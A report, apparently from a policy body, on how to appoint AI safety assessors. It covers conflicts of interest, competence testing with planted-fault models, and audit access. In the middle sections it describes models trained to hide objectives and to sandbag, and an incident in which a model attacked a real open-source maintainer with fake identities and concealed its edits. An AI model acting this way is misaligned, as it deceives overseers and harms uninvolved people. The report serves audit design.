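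Readers of an AI safety report have no known answer to check its findings against. A reader who learns that the lead assessor owns shares in the developer still doesn't know how much less to trust a finding of "low risk". Disclosure is more useful to the body that appoints the assessor. If it learns of a tie before work starts, it can choose another assessor or keep the conflicted person from working on the conclusions. The assessor should therefore tell the appointing body about any ties to the developer first, then publish them with the report.

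### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after overstating its profits. The firm's founder had become known for refusing to approve a client's inflated earnings. By 2000, Enron was paying the firm about $25 million a year for its audit and about $27 million for other work, and staff regularly moved between the two companies.

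Andersen had an internal check, the Professional Standards Group, meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but Moore and colleagues report that the firm's top management overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

The SEC had tried to forbid many such consulting arrangements in June 2000. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the SEC a letter defending Andersen's double role, but Andersen's lead audit partner at Enron had written the letter. The large accounting firms lobbied hard against the plan, and 46 members of Congress questioned it. The SEC settled for a rule requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services. That rule did not prevent the collapse of Enron or WorldCom, another Andersen client.

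Congress went further in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, but the ban doesn't cover tax work, and a new oversight board can grant exemptions case by case. The lead partner must change every five years, though the firm can stay. The act also makes a firm give up an audit for a year if a member of its audit team becomes the client's chief executive or takes one of a few senior finance posts. This rule doesn't apply when an auditor leaves for a more junior job with the client. Moore and colleagues call these limits on movement clearly insufficient, since auditors at all levels take jobs with clients.

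Nobody can show that consulting fees caused Andersen's failure at Enron. Moore and colleagues compare the problem to proving that smoking caused one patient's cancer, and they acknowledge that studies of many audits disagree about whether consulting fees bias auditors. The case for banning assessors from selling other services to the developers they assess is strongest when they would later have to judge what they helped create. For example, a firm that helped a developer build a filter to block questions about weapons would have to criticise its own work if the filter failed.

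Moore and colleagues propose going beyond the act in five ways. Audit firms would sell only audits. They would serve a fixed term, during which they could not be dismissed, and then another firm would take over. They would bar their staff from joining a client they had audited. The board's audit committee would choose the auditor. Auditors would make their own assessments instead of only ratifying the client's accounts. An AI assessor could apply this last idea with little extra work by writing down its own estimate of a model's risk before reading the developer's safety report, and later explaining any change to that estimate.

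### The certificates behind Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a fire spread up the cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that manufacturers of the cladding and insulation had deliberately misled the market about fire safety, and that the bodies responsible for checking their products had made this easier.

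The British Board of Agrément, a commercial body that certifies building products, had issued a certificate for the type of cladding panel used on the tower. The inquiry blamed the board's incompetence, its failure to follow its own checks and an ingrained willingness to accommodate customers. It traced these faults to the board's failure to manage the conflict between attracting customers and being rigorous on behalf of the people who relied on its certificates. Another certifier, Local Authority Building Control, failed for years to take basic steps to ensure that its insulation certificates were accurate.

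The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory, ran a fire test for the insulation maker Celotex in 2014. The test wall contained extra fire-resistant boards that helped it pass, and the test report did not mention them. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the laboratory was complicit.

The UK Accreditation Service accredits certifiers such as these. The inquiry found that its assessments lacked rigour, that it did not always follow up the failings it identified, and that it relied too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. If an AI assessor is accredited, it is therefore worth asking how the accreditor checked for conflicts of interest, and whether it looked at anything beyond the assessor's own declarations.

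In this case, a general wish to keep customers happy was enough to put pressure on certifiers, whether or not they had one dominant client or a large consulting contract.

### The same ties in AI

AI developers accept that evaluators should be independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This independence is hard to achieve, as Anthropic's own arrangements show.

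In September 2026 Anthropic announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic as evaluators, with access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly, though it says that pooled or government money would be better.

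A ban on selling consulting to the auditee would miss much of Accenture's relationship with Anthropic, because Accenture is the customer in the Claude Code business. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it could lose work if its report made those clients nervous about Claude. An appointing body that asked only what the assessor sells to the auditee would overlook this larger interest, though none of this shows that Accenture's evaluators will be lenient.

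Assessors' staff often have ties to developers' staff because the field is small. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of evaluators that overlaps heavily with developers' staff. The two groups share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues warn of an ideological "monoculture", in which evaluators might unintentionally overlook the same things as the developers they assess.

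METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably fail the independence test for accountants, who would count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. This is a fair criticism of how independent METR appears, but it does not show that a friendship changed any of METR's findings, and METR was open about the ties.

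The prospect of a future job with a developer may influence an assessor more than a past one, and the prospect of being bought by a developer can influence a whole firm. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI and hired its chief executive. Scale published rankings of AI models, including Meta's, and the US government's AI Safety Institute had chosen Scale that February as its first outside evaluator. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software companies use to test AI applications for security flaws. The founders of a small assessment firm may reasonably see a sale to a developer as their best chance of becoming wealthy. The contract should require the assessor to report any talks about a sale or investment immediately, and should let the appointing body transfer the work.

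Funders shared by the assessor and the developer are a less visible conflict. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support for assessors as unpredictable and insufficient, which makes each large donor more important. Some donors have also invested in developers. Jaan Tallinn, for example, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is a major donor to AI safety organisations. Such a donor may sincerely want strict assessments but would lose money if one hurt the developer. The forum post *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend critically on one funder and that AI companies should hold no seats on an evaluator's board. The appointing body should also ask whether any of the assessor's large funders owns part of the auditee.

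A developer's goodwill matters most to an assessor whose research depends on access to its models. Developers decide who may examine their models and how, and researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Closer access can deepen the dependence. In October 2026 six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can see far more than outsiders can, but they work every day beside the people they may have to criticise. Rotating them back to METR's own office every few months, and having colleagues who stayed outside write the conclusions, would limit the effect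 on their judgement.

### Late disclosure at FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI, without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for the work. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

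OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that it was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not have. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this until around the time of o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

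No evidence emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. The publicly released o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025, but that was a different version of the model with less computing power. Even so, readers could not judge the original score properly without knowing that the company reporting it had commissioned the test and held most of the answers. An assessor should refuse any contract that stops it from naming its funders.

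The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, has since published a standard for such work, AEF-1. Brundage and colleagues report that it requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and cite it for the rule that payment must not depend on results. The standard also has prominent rules on financial stakes, dependence on one client and the separation of assessment from consulting. Its disclosure rule would have revealed OpenAI's role in FrontierMath from the start, but OpenAI would still have had the solutions. A buyer should treat compliance with AEF-1 as a minimum and ask separately what the assessor has done about each tie it disclosed.

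### Three hard cases

A biosecurity expert who used to work for the auditee might still hold $2 million of its shares, which the company's rules prevent the expert from selling. If a critical report delayed a product and the shares fell by 5%, the expert would lose $100,000, possibly more than the fee for the work. This person should not lead the assessment, decide how much help from a model counts as dangerous, or sign the conclusion. If no equally good expert without shares is available, this person may write test questions and grade answers. The lead should mix answers from the auditee's model with answers from other companies' models and remove the names, so that the expert can't tell which grades would affect the shares. A second grader without a stake should grade a sample of the same answers. An expert who is free to sell the shares should do so before starting.

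A non-profit that takes free model credits is easier to accept, but the purpose of the credits matters. Credits that it uses to test the developer's model are a cost of the assessment, and the contract should guarantee them whatever the findings. Credits for its other research are a gift. Suppose the non-profit spends $5 million a year and receives $800,000 of credits, of which the assessment uses $300,000. The remaining $500,000 is a tenth of its budget, and the developer could withdraw it after an unwelcome report. The non-profit should pay for those credits or get them from another source, and it can then take the appointment. If it can't, the appointing body should assume that it depends on the developer and have a second assessor review its conclusions.

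The hardest case is a government institute whose ministry also wants to work with the developer. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which in 2025 signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to explore using their models in public services. The institute has one of the largest teams in the field and can work with secret information about weapons, so it should run tests, but its findings should not be the only basis for a public assurance that a model is safe. Its director should have the power to publish findings without a minister's approval, and an assessor outside government should receive the same results and write its own conclusion. If the ministry refuses both conditions, nobody should treat the institute's silence about a model as evidence that the model is safe.

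### Strict bans and the small pool of experts

Many experts on the most advanced AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and Brundage and colleagues fear that excluding them all could leave too few assessors. They propose stricter rules for lead assessors than for subcontractors. The lead should hold no direct equity in the company being assessed, while others on the team should disclose what they hold. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee of a developer could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

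A team might report more serious problems if a conflicted expert works under an unconflicted lead than if the expert leads the team or is left out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team led by the expert detects 80% of serious problems and reports 60% of those, or 48% of the total. A team without the expert detects only 50% but reports 90% of those, or 45% of the total. With the expert under an unconflicted lead, the team might detect 75% and report 85% of those, or about 64% of the total. The advantage disappears if the lead simply passes on whatever the expert says.

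Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead could serve as a front for a subcontractor who does the real work. They answer that this could happen under any conflict rules, and that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in finance. The objection is more serious than they allow, because people readily approve a biased judgement that someone else has made. A signature helps only if the lead understands the subject well enough to disagree with the subcontractor. Many leads will not know enough biology to do that, so a second specialist should check the work in that field.

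The rules below apply this division to all five ties. The periods are matters of judgement, as nobody has tested them in AI.

| Tie to the auditee | Lead assessor | Specialist or subcontractor |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | None in the household, apart from broad index funds | Declared; blind grading and no part in the conclusion |
| Other services | None by the firm or its parent for two years before, or during, the work | None on the system under test |
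| Past employment | Left at least two years ago | Does not assess anything they worked on |
| Future employment | Does not join the auditee for a year afterwards | No job talks during the work |
| Shared funders | No funder with a large stake in the auditee supplies over 10% of income | Declared |
| Goodwill | Contract guarantees access, computing and the right to publish | Same protection through the lead's contract |

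Under these rules, Accenture could supply specialists for an assessment of Anthropic but could not lead it. METR could lead it if its contract guaranteed access and publication, and if the people in charge had no close personal ties to the staff whose work they judged.

Exceptions will be necessary while experts are scarce, and the appointing body should publish each one with its reason and an end date. It can also reduce the need for exceptions by recruiting from outside the developers' social circle, for example from hospital laboratories, bank security teams and forensic science, where examiners already work with safeguards against their own bias. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of assessors, a complaints process and published disciplinary decisions. If the register also listed each lead assessor's past employers and financial interests,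 a journalist or rival firm could challenge a false declaration. The appointing body would then not have to rely on the assessor's honesty, the way the accreditor did before Grenfell.

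## Testing whether the assessor is competent

An assessor with no ties to the developer can still miss a serious problem. Appointing bodies usually judge competence by credentials, such as degrees, years of experience and accreditations. These are easy to check and rule out some unsuitable candidates, but two people with the same credentials may find very different numbers of faults. A more direct test is to give candidates something with known faults and count how many they find. Appointing bodies need to use both methods, because a practical test can cover only part of the job.

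### Europe's inspection of its medical device certifiers

In the European Union, most higher-risk medical devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates to certify products against EU law. Each country used to supervise its own notified bodies. After the scandal over PIP breast implants, the European Commission and the member states began to inspect them jointly, with officials from other countries taking part in each visit. This voluntary programme began in January 2013, according to Maxwell's *Joint assessments of EU medtech notified bodies showing results*. That September, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) set rules for designating and supervising the bodies. It clarified the criteria they had to meet, according to EUbusiness' *Improving the safety of medical devices* (2013).

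SRA's *Report highlights flaws among EU device notified bodies* said the inspections up to May 2014 left regulators both reassured and concerned. Staff expertise was one of the concerns. Clinica's *EU notified body joint assessments* reported that a number of bodies could not produce enough evidence that the people they used for assessments had suitable qualifications and experience. When members of the bodies' trade association, Team-NB, audited themselves, more than half of the failings concerned the qualification of assessment staff or their assignment to jobs, according to Clinica's *TEAM-NB self-auditing scheme shows areas of challenge for EU notified bodies*.

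A skilled engineer's badly kept personnel file would have counted as a failing here, so a missing record does not prove that an assessor is incompetent. The problems with assignment are more worrying, because a body can employ an excellent heart specialist and still send that person a file on hip implants.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) made the rules stricter and required every notified body to apply again for designation. It also requires documented procedures for assigning qualified people to each assessment. Someone who reviews product files, for example, needs a relevant degree and four years' experience with healthcare products, including two with the kind of device or technology under review. Citeline's *How Notified Bodies Must Ensure Appropriately Qualified Staff Assess Each IVD* describes EU guidance for laboratory tests, which goes further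 by using a list of codes to match staff to types of device.

Roughly 80 bodies certified medical devices when the joint assessments began. By November 2024, 51 were designated under the new regulation, its companion for laboratory tests, or both (Austrian National Public Health Institute, 2025). The count was again 51 in a later survey (Austrian National Public Health Institute, 2026). Some bodies merged or decided that the new rules cost too much, and British bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the EU, so the drop does not measure how many bodies were incompetent.

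The European practice of approving people for named tasks would work well for AI, where "AI expert" can mean almost anything. A requirement for four years' experience would work less well, because very few people were testing AI models for dangerous capabilities in 2022, and the methods they used then would be of limited help with a model that works alone for days. Even Europe's stricter rules mostly concern what assessors have studied and where they have worked, and a regulator could confirm all of this without learning how many faults an assessor misses.

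### What affects how many problems factory auditors report

Big brands send auditors to their suppliers' factories to look for child labour, unsafe buildings, unpaid overtime and other breaches of their codes of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Audit teams reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, were all male, or included someone who had audited the same factory before. They also reported fewer when the supplier, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit, which fits the evidence on fees from Gujarat.

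The researchers could count only the violations that auditors recorded, so a low count might mean a better factory rather than a less thorough auditor. They used statistical controls to compare similar factories, but nobody assigned the teams at random. The results are still useful because they come from auditors doing ordinary work. They also give some support for using credentials to judge competence, since training and experience were associated with more recorded violations.

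The result on repeat visits is a problem for AI assessment, because assessors have good reason to stay with one developer for several years. Keeping the same firm but replacing some of its assessors each year would retain most of the knowledge. One of several possible explanations for the result on all-male teams is that workers tell different things to different interviewers. An AI company's staff might also talk more freely to some assessors than to others, so a team that will interview them should include people with different backgrounds.

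### The skills each assessment needs

Brundage and colleagues list AI evaluation, safety, security and governance as the minimum expertise for a full audit, with specialists added for subjects such as biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum expects an assessor to have technical skill in AI, knowledge of the particular risk, and enough statistics to handle results that vary from run to run. Few people have all of this expertise, so the appointing body should judge the team as a whole. The table gives a profile for each of four common assessments and a practical exercise to test whether a team fits it.

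| Assessment | What the team must be able to do | Exercise for candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Tell textbook knowledge from practical help in a laboratory; design trials with human participants; protect hazardous information | Criticise an existing test and name the parts of real laboratory work that it leaves out |
| Cyber | Attack realistic networks; build test networks and keep a model inside them | Build a small test network, run a model in it and account for everything the model did |
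| Misalignment | Train and modify models; interpret long records of a model's actions; design experiments that separate inability from unwillingness | Find a hidden fault in a prepared model |
| Organisational | Interview staff; follow a decision through company records; judge information security | Find the broken commitments in a file of invented company records |

The exercises needn't be expensive. For the organisational exercise, the organiser could write a file of minutes, emails and test reports in which a manager approves a model's release two days before the safety tests finish. A candidate that only checks whether each document exists will miss the early approval.

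Every team should also be able to find mistakes in an evaluation itself. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeating a developer's tests often reveals small but important problems, such as an unnoticed bias in the scoring method or results that change when a question is slightly reworded. An organiser could give candidates a working evaluation with a planted error, such as a scoring program that counts a model's refusal to answer as proof that it doesn't know the answer. A candidate that only reproduces the low score has confirmed the calculation but missed that the test measures the wrong thing.

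Skills in this field go out of date quickly. Partnership on AI recommends that overseeing bodies regularly check assurance providers' competence against an agreed framework of skills and require continued training. No such framework is generally accepted yet. Until one is, an appointing body could repeat its practical tests every year, and sooner if developers release models that work substantially differently.

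### How a lead assessor answers for subcontractors

Few organisations have every skill a full audit needs, so most full audits will involve subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues say that one lead auditor should take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report. They also warn that specialists can miss problems that fall between their areas. For example, a security firm might check whether outsiders can steal a model while the AI team checks how the model behaves, and neither might look for data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from). The lead auditor should therefore see the security firm's findings even if the developer hired that firm separately.

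The EU's medical device rules are a helpful model. A notified body may use outside experts for parts of a review, but it cannot subcontract the whole review, and it remains fully responsible for the result. It must also know enough about each field to judge whether an outside expert's opinion is sound.

Few AI assessors could meet that last requirement in every field, so a second specialist should check work that the lead doesn't understand. The lead can still ask what evidence would have changed the subcontractor's conclusion, and whether the subcontractor looked for it. It can require records detailed enough for another team to repeat the tests. It can also write the same duties of confidentiality and disclosure into the subcontractor's contract, which lawyers call "flow-down".

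The people who will do the assessment should be the ones who take the competence test. Otherwise, a large firm could have its best researchers take the test and then send recent graduates to the developer. The contract should name the key staff, and the appointing body should test any replacements.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 and 17025 show

Candidates may present accreditation under international standards as proof of competence. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It sets requirements for how those bodies run audits and what their auditors must know. Accreditation under it is good evidence that a firm can check whether a developer has a process for assessing risks and follows it. That covers part of the organisational profile, but the standard doesn't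 require anyone to look for dangerous capabilities in a model.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the general standard for testing laboratories and is closer to what AI evaluators do. A laboratory gets accreditation for particular methods, and it has to show that its results are valid. One way is proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their answers. The usual score is

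z = (x − X) ÷ σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers reasonable. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond −3 or 3 is not. If a water sample contains 10 micrograms of lead per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 12.5 scores 2.5, which is a warning.

Proficiency testing measures performance, so it is more informative to an appointing body than a certificate. One known weakness is that laboratories may take special care with a sample they recognise as a test. In AI, there is also no accepted value to compare results with, since an assessor who disagrees with all the others may simply be better at elicitation. A proficiency test for AI assessors therefore needs a model whose true condition the organiser already knows, and the surest way to know it is to create the fault. This report calls such an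 exercise a seeded-fault test.

### A model with a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known exercise of this kind, an "auditing game", in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and then asked other teams to discover it.

The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 biases that these programs supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the language model on documents describing the biases, then trained it to exploit most of them, and finally trained it not to admit this. The model then tried to get high scores from its reward model even when this made its answers worse. It also exploited biases that it had read about but had not been trained to exploit, which gave the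 researchers some assurance that they had planted a general aim and not just a set of habits. Any organiser of a seeded-fault test needs a similar check that the fault is present.

Four teams then had three days to investigate the model. They knew that something might be wrong with it, but not what. Three teams had the model's training data and its weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. All three found the hidden objective. Between them, they searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used a technique that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, among other methods. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

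Access probably mattered a great deal, but we can't be sure it decided the result, because only one team lacked deep access and its members may also have differed in skill or luck. The game is even weaker evidence of how good each successful team is, because a team that finds only 60% of such objectives would still succeed on a single model more often than not.

### AuditBench and other tests with known answers

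Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a larger set of 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted faults, such as secret loyalty to a country or excessive deference to the user. The models do not disclose their faults when asked. The researchers used the set to compare auditing tools, which they gave to an AI agent that carried out the audits by itself.

Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent when it had to decide how to use them. The agent did best with tools that needed only the model's inputs and outputs, especially those that used another AI model to generate many varied prompts. In the 2025 game, by contrast, the only team limited to inputs and outputs failed, though an automated agent and a team of researchers may be good at different things. A list of a candidate's tools therefore gives an appointing body little evidence of what the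 candidate will find with them.

The difficulty of the audit also depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made the task harder still. If the organiser of a test plants every fault by the same method, the test could therefore favour a candidate that happens to know how to detect faults planted that way.

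Faults appear to be harder to find when a model is concealing its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a second team could not reliably tell these from the normal ones. An assessor that claims it can rule out such behaviour should have to demonstrate this on prepared models.

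AI agents may eventually take over part of this work. In July 2025 Anthropic tested an automated investigator on the model from the original auditing game. The investigator identified the model's hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and 42% of the time when a second system combined the findings of many attempts. If a candidate relies on such agents, the appointing body should have the candidate use them in the test as it would on the job.

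### How much ten planted faults can show

Suppose an organiser plants ten faults and requires candidates to find at least eight. If a candidate finds each fault with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms are the chances of finding exactly eight, nine and ten faults. For an assessor who finds 90% of faults, they are 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, which add up to 93%. For one who finds 60%, they are 0.121, 0.040 and 0.006, which add up to about 17%.

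| Faults the assessor finds in the long run | Chance of finding 8 of 10 or more | Chance of finding 16 of 20 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% |
| 70% | 38% | 24% |
| 60% | 17% | 5% |

A test with ten faults can usually separate good assessors from poor ones, but it can't rank the good ones. If the pass mark is 80%, an assessor who finds 80% of faults on average will fail almost a third of the time. Doubling the number of faults makes a weak candidate much less likely to pass, but does little to help an assessor whose true rate is exactly 80%.

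The share of weak assessors among those who pass also depends on who applies. If half of the candidates find 90% of faults and half find 60%, about 15% of those who pass will be weak. If three-quarters of the candidates are weak, which is possible in a new field with a shortage of auditors, the figure rises to 35%. Retakes raise the share further, because a candidate who finds 60% of faults has a 42% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The organiser should therefore limit attempts, use new faults each time and publish any failed attempts along with the pass.

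These calculations assume that the faults are independent. Ten faults planted by one method are closer to one test than to ten, because a candidate whose technique doesn't work on that method may miss them all. The organiser should vary the faults and how it plants them.

If a test contains only faulty models, a candidate that declares every model dangerous will score ten out of ten. The organiser therefore needs to mix in clean models, without telling candidates how many there are, and limit the number of false alarms. With ten clean models and a limit of two false alarms, a candidate with a 10% false-alarm rate would meet the limit 93% of the time, and one with a 40% rate would do so 17% of the time. A candidate that finds 90% of faults and has a 10% false-alarm rate would pass both parts of the test 86% of the time.

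False alarms matter because serious problems may be uncommon. If one model in five has a serious problem and an assessor finds 90% of them, a false-alarm rate of 10% means that 69% of its warnings are correct. At a rate of 40%, only 36% are correct, and developers would soon have good reason to ignore them. A model with no planted problems may still have faults of its own, so if a candidate reports an unexpected problem in one, the organiser should look into it before marking it as a mistake.

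A test with 20 models would occupy a team for 12 working weeks if it allowed three days for each, as the 2025 game did. To save time, an appointing body could use mostly shorter cases, such as flawed evaluations and invented company records, and add two or three full investigations of a model. Several bodies could also share the cost and accept one another's results. AuditBench's public models are suitable for practice, but a candidate may have studied them, so a real test needs private ones.

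### Faults that nobody planted

An assessor that finds planted faults may still miss natural ones. A candidate in a test knows that the organiser has probably hidden something, and will search longer than it might in a routine audit. The organiser can plant only faults that someone has thought of. A planted behaviour also usually comes from a short, separate stage of training, which may leave clearer traces than a tendency that developed gradually while the model learned to complete difficult tasks.

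A natural fault of this last kind became known in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. In one run, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

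The evaluation consisted of 122 runs with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, and 17 of the actions came from Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. Arghire (2026) reported in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic called the behaviour severe.

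During the attack, the model referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained its conduct by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They started from a summary of the model's work just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

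An assessor who had only questioned Mythos 5 about right and wrong would have been reassured. Yet six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A candidate for misalignment work should therefore be able to observe a model throughout a long, frustrating task, and the competence test should include at least one fault that appears only during such a task.

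The candidate also needs to judge whether a model's stated reasons are sound. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file wasn't evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the convenient conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect that training for task completion caused this, but they knew too little about the training to be sure. They also report that Anthropic's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

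A competent assessor examines good results as carefully as bad ones. The researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer models in 1% or less. But the newer models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real, but a weaker assessor might have reported it as a success.

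An organiser could test candidates on known natural incidents by giving them a mixture of records from runs with and without unsanctioned actions and seeing which they flag. Anthropic has done something similar by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records that found three cases of its models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems. The search had left out a set of records containing a fourth case. Anthropic's later scan of about 481 million records found all four known cases and no others as serious.

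Finding the known cases is encouraging, but four is a small number. A scan that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also already knew what these four looked like. An assessor that searches for incidents and reports finding none should say how many known cases it used to test the search and how many of those the search found.

### Containing the assessor's own tests

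AISI had one of the largest technical teams in the field, and its test still reached real people. It had given the models internet access because a human attacker would have it, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. Both were common practice. The models had no instruction to use the internet only for the task, as Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) also noted.

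AISI also made plain mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to treat the intended route to solving the task as unworkable. This may have encouraged it to look for other routes, although it also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. Nobody was watching the runs live. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

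The four cases in Anthropic's own records had a different cause. They all happened in evaluations that a single outside partner had built. The partner told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August.

Strict containment can lead an assessor to underestimate the danger, because a model without internet access may fail at an attack that it could carry out with ordinary online tools. A simulated internet partly solves this problem. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced the attacks in simulation, so observing this fault in Mythos 5 did not require a live connection. Simulation may become harder to rely on, however, since GPT-6 Astra's output in 89% of runs included a statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated.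 If an assessor does need a live connection, it can allow access to only the sites that the task requires.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident. By October it had tightened its control of internet access, introduced live monitoring, changed how it designs evaluations and resumed most of its testing, according to its account of 23 October, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI also says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, which is a sensible requirement for any assessor of cyber capabilities or misalignment. The assessor should justify each connection to the outside world, have someone on duty who can stop a run, and confirm before each run that the task has a legitimate solution.

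An appointing body should also ask candidates about their own incidents. AISI, for example, notified GitHub and the people affected, published its mistakes, and shared its records with METR for an independent review. A candidate that has run hundreds of cyber tests and reports no incidents may have excellent containment, or it may never have searched its records.

The appointing body can test containment directly. With the candidate's general consent, but without announcing the date, it can place a harmless program in the test network and have it try to contact an outside address. If the message arrives, the network is open. How long the candidate takes to report it shows how well its monitoring works. At AISI in July, this took about three days.

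## Giving the assessor enough access and direct evidence

A skilled and independent assessor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company being assessed supplies all the evidence. That happened at Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

### What Wirecard's auditor accepted

Wirecard claimed that a trustee held much of its cash in escrow accounts in Asia. EY audited Wirecard for a decade. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* cites people with first-hand knowledge who said that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not ask OCBC, the Singapore bank supposedly holding the money, to confirm the balances. An auditor at another firm called such a check "equivalent to day-one training at audit school". EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee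 and from Wirecard itself.

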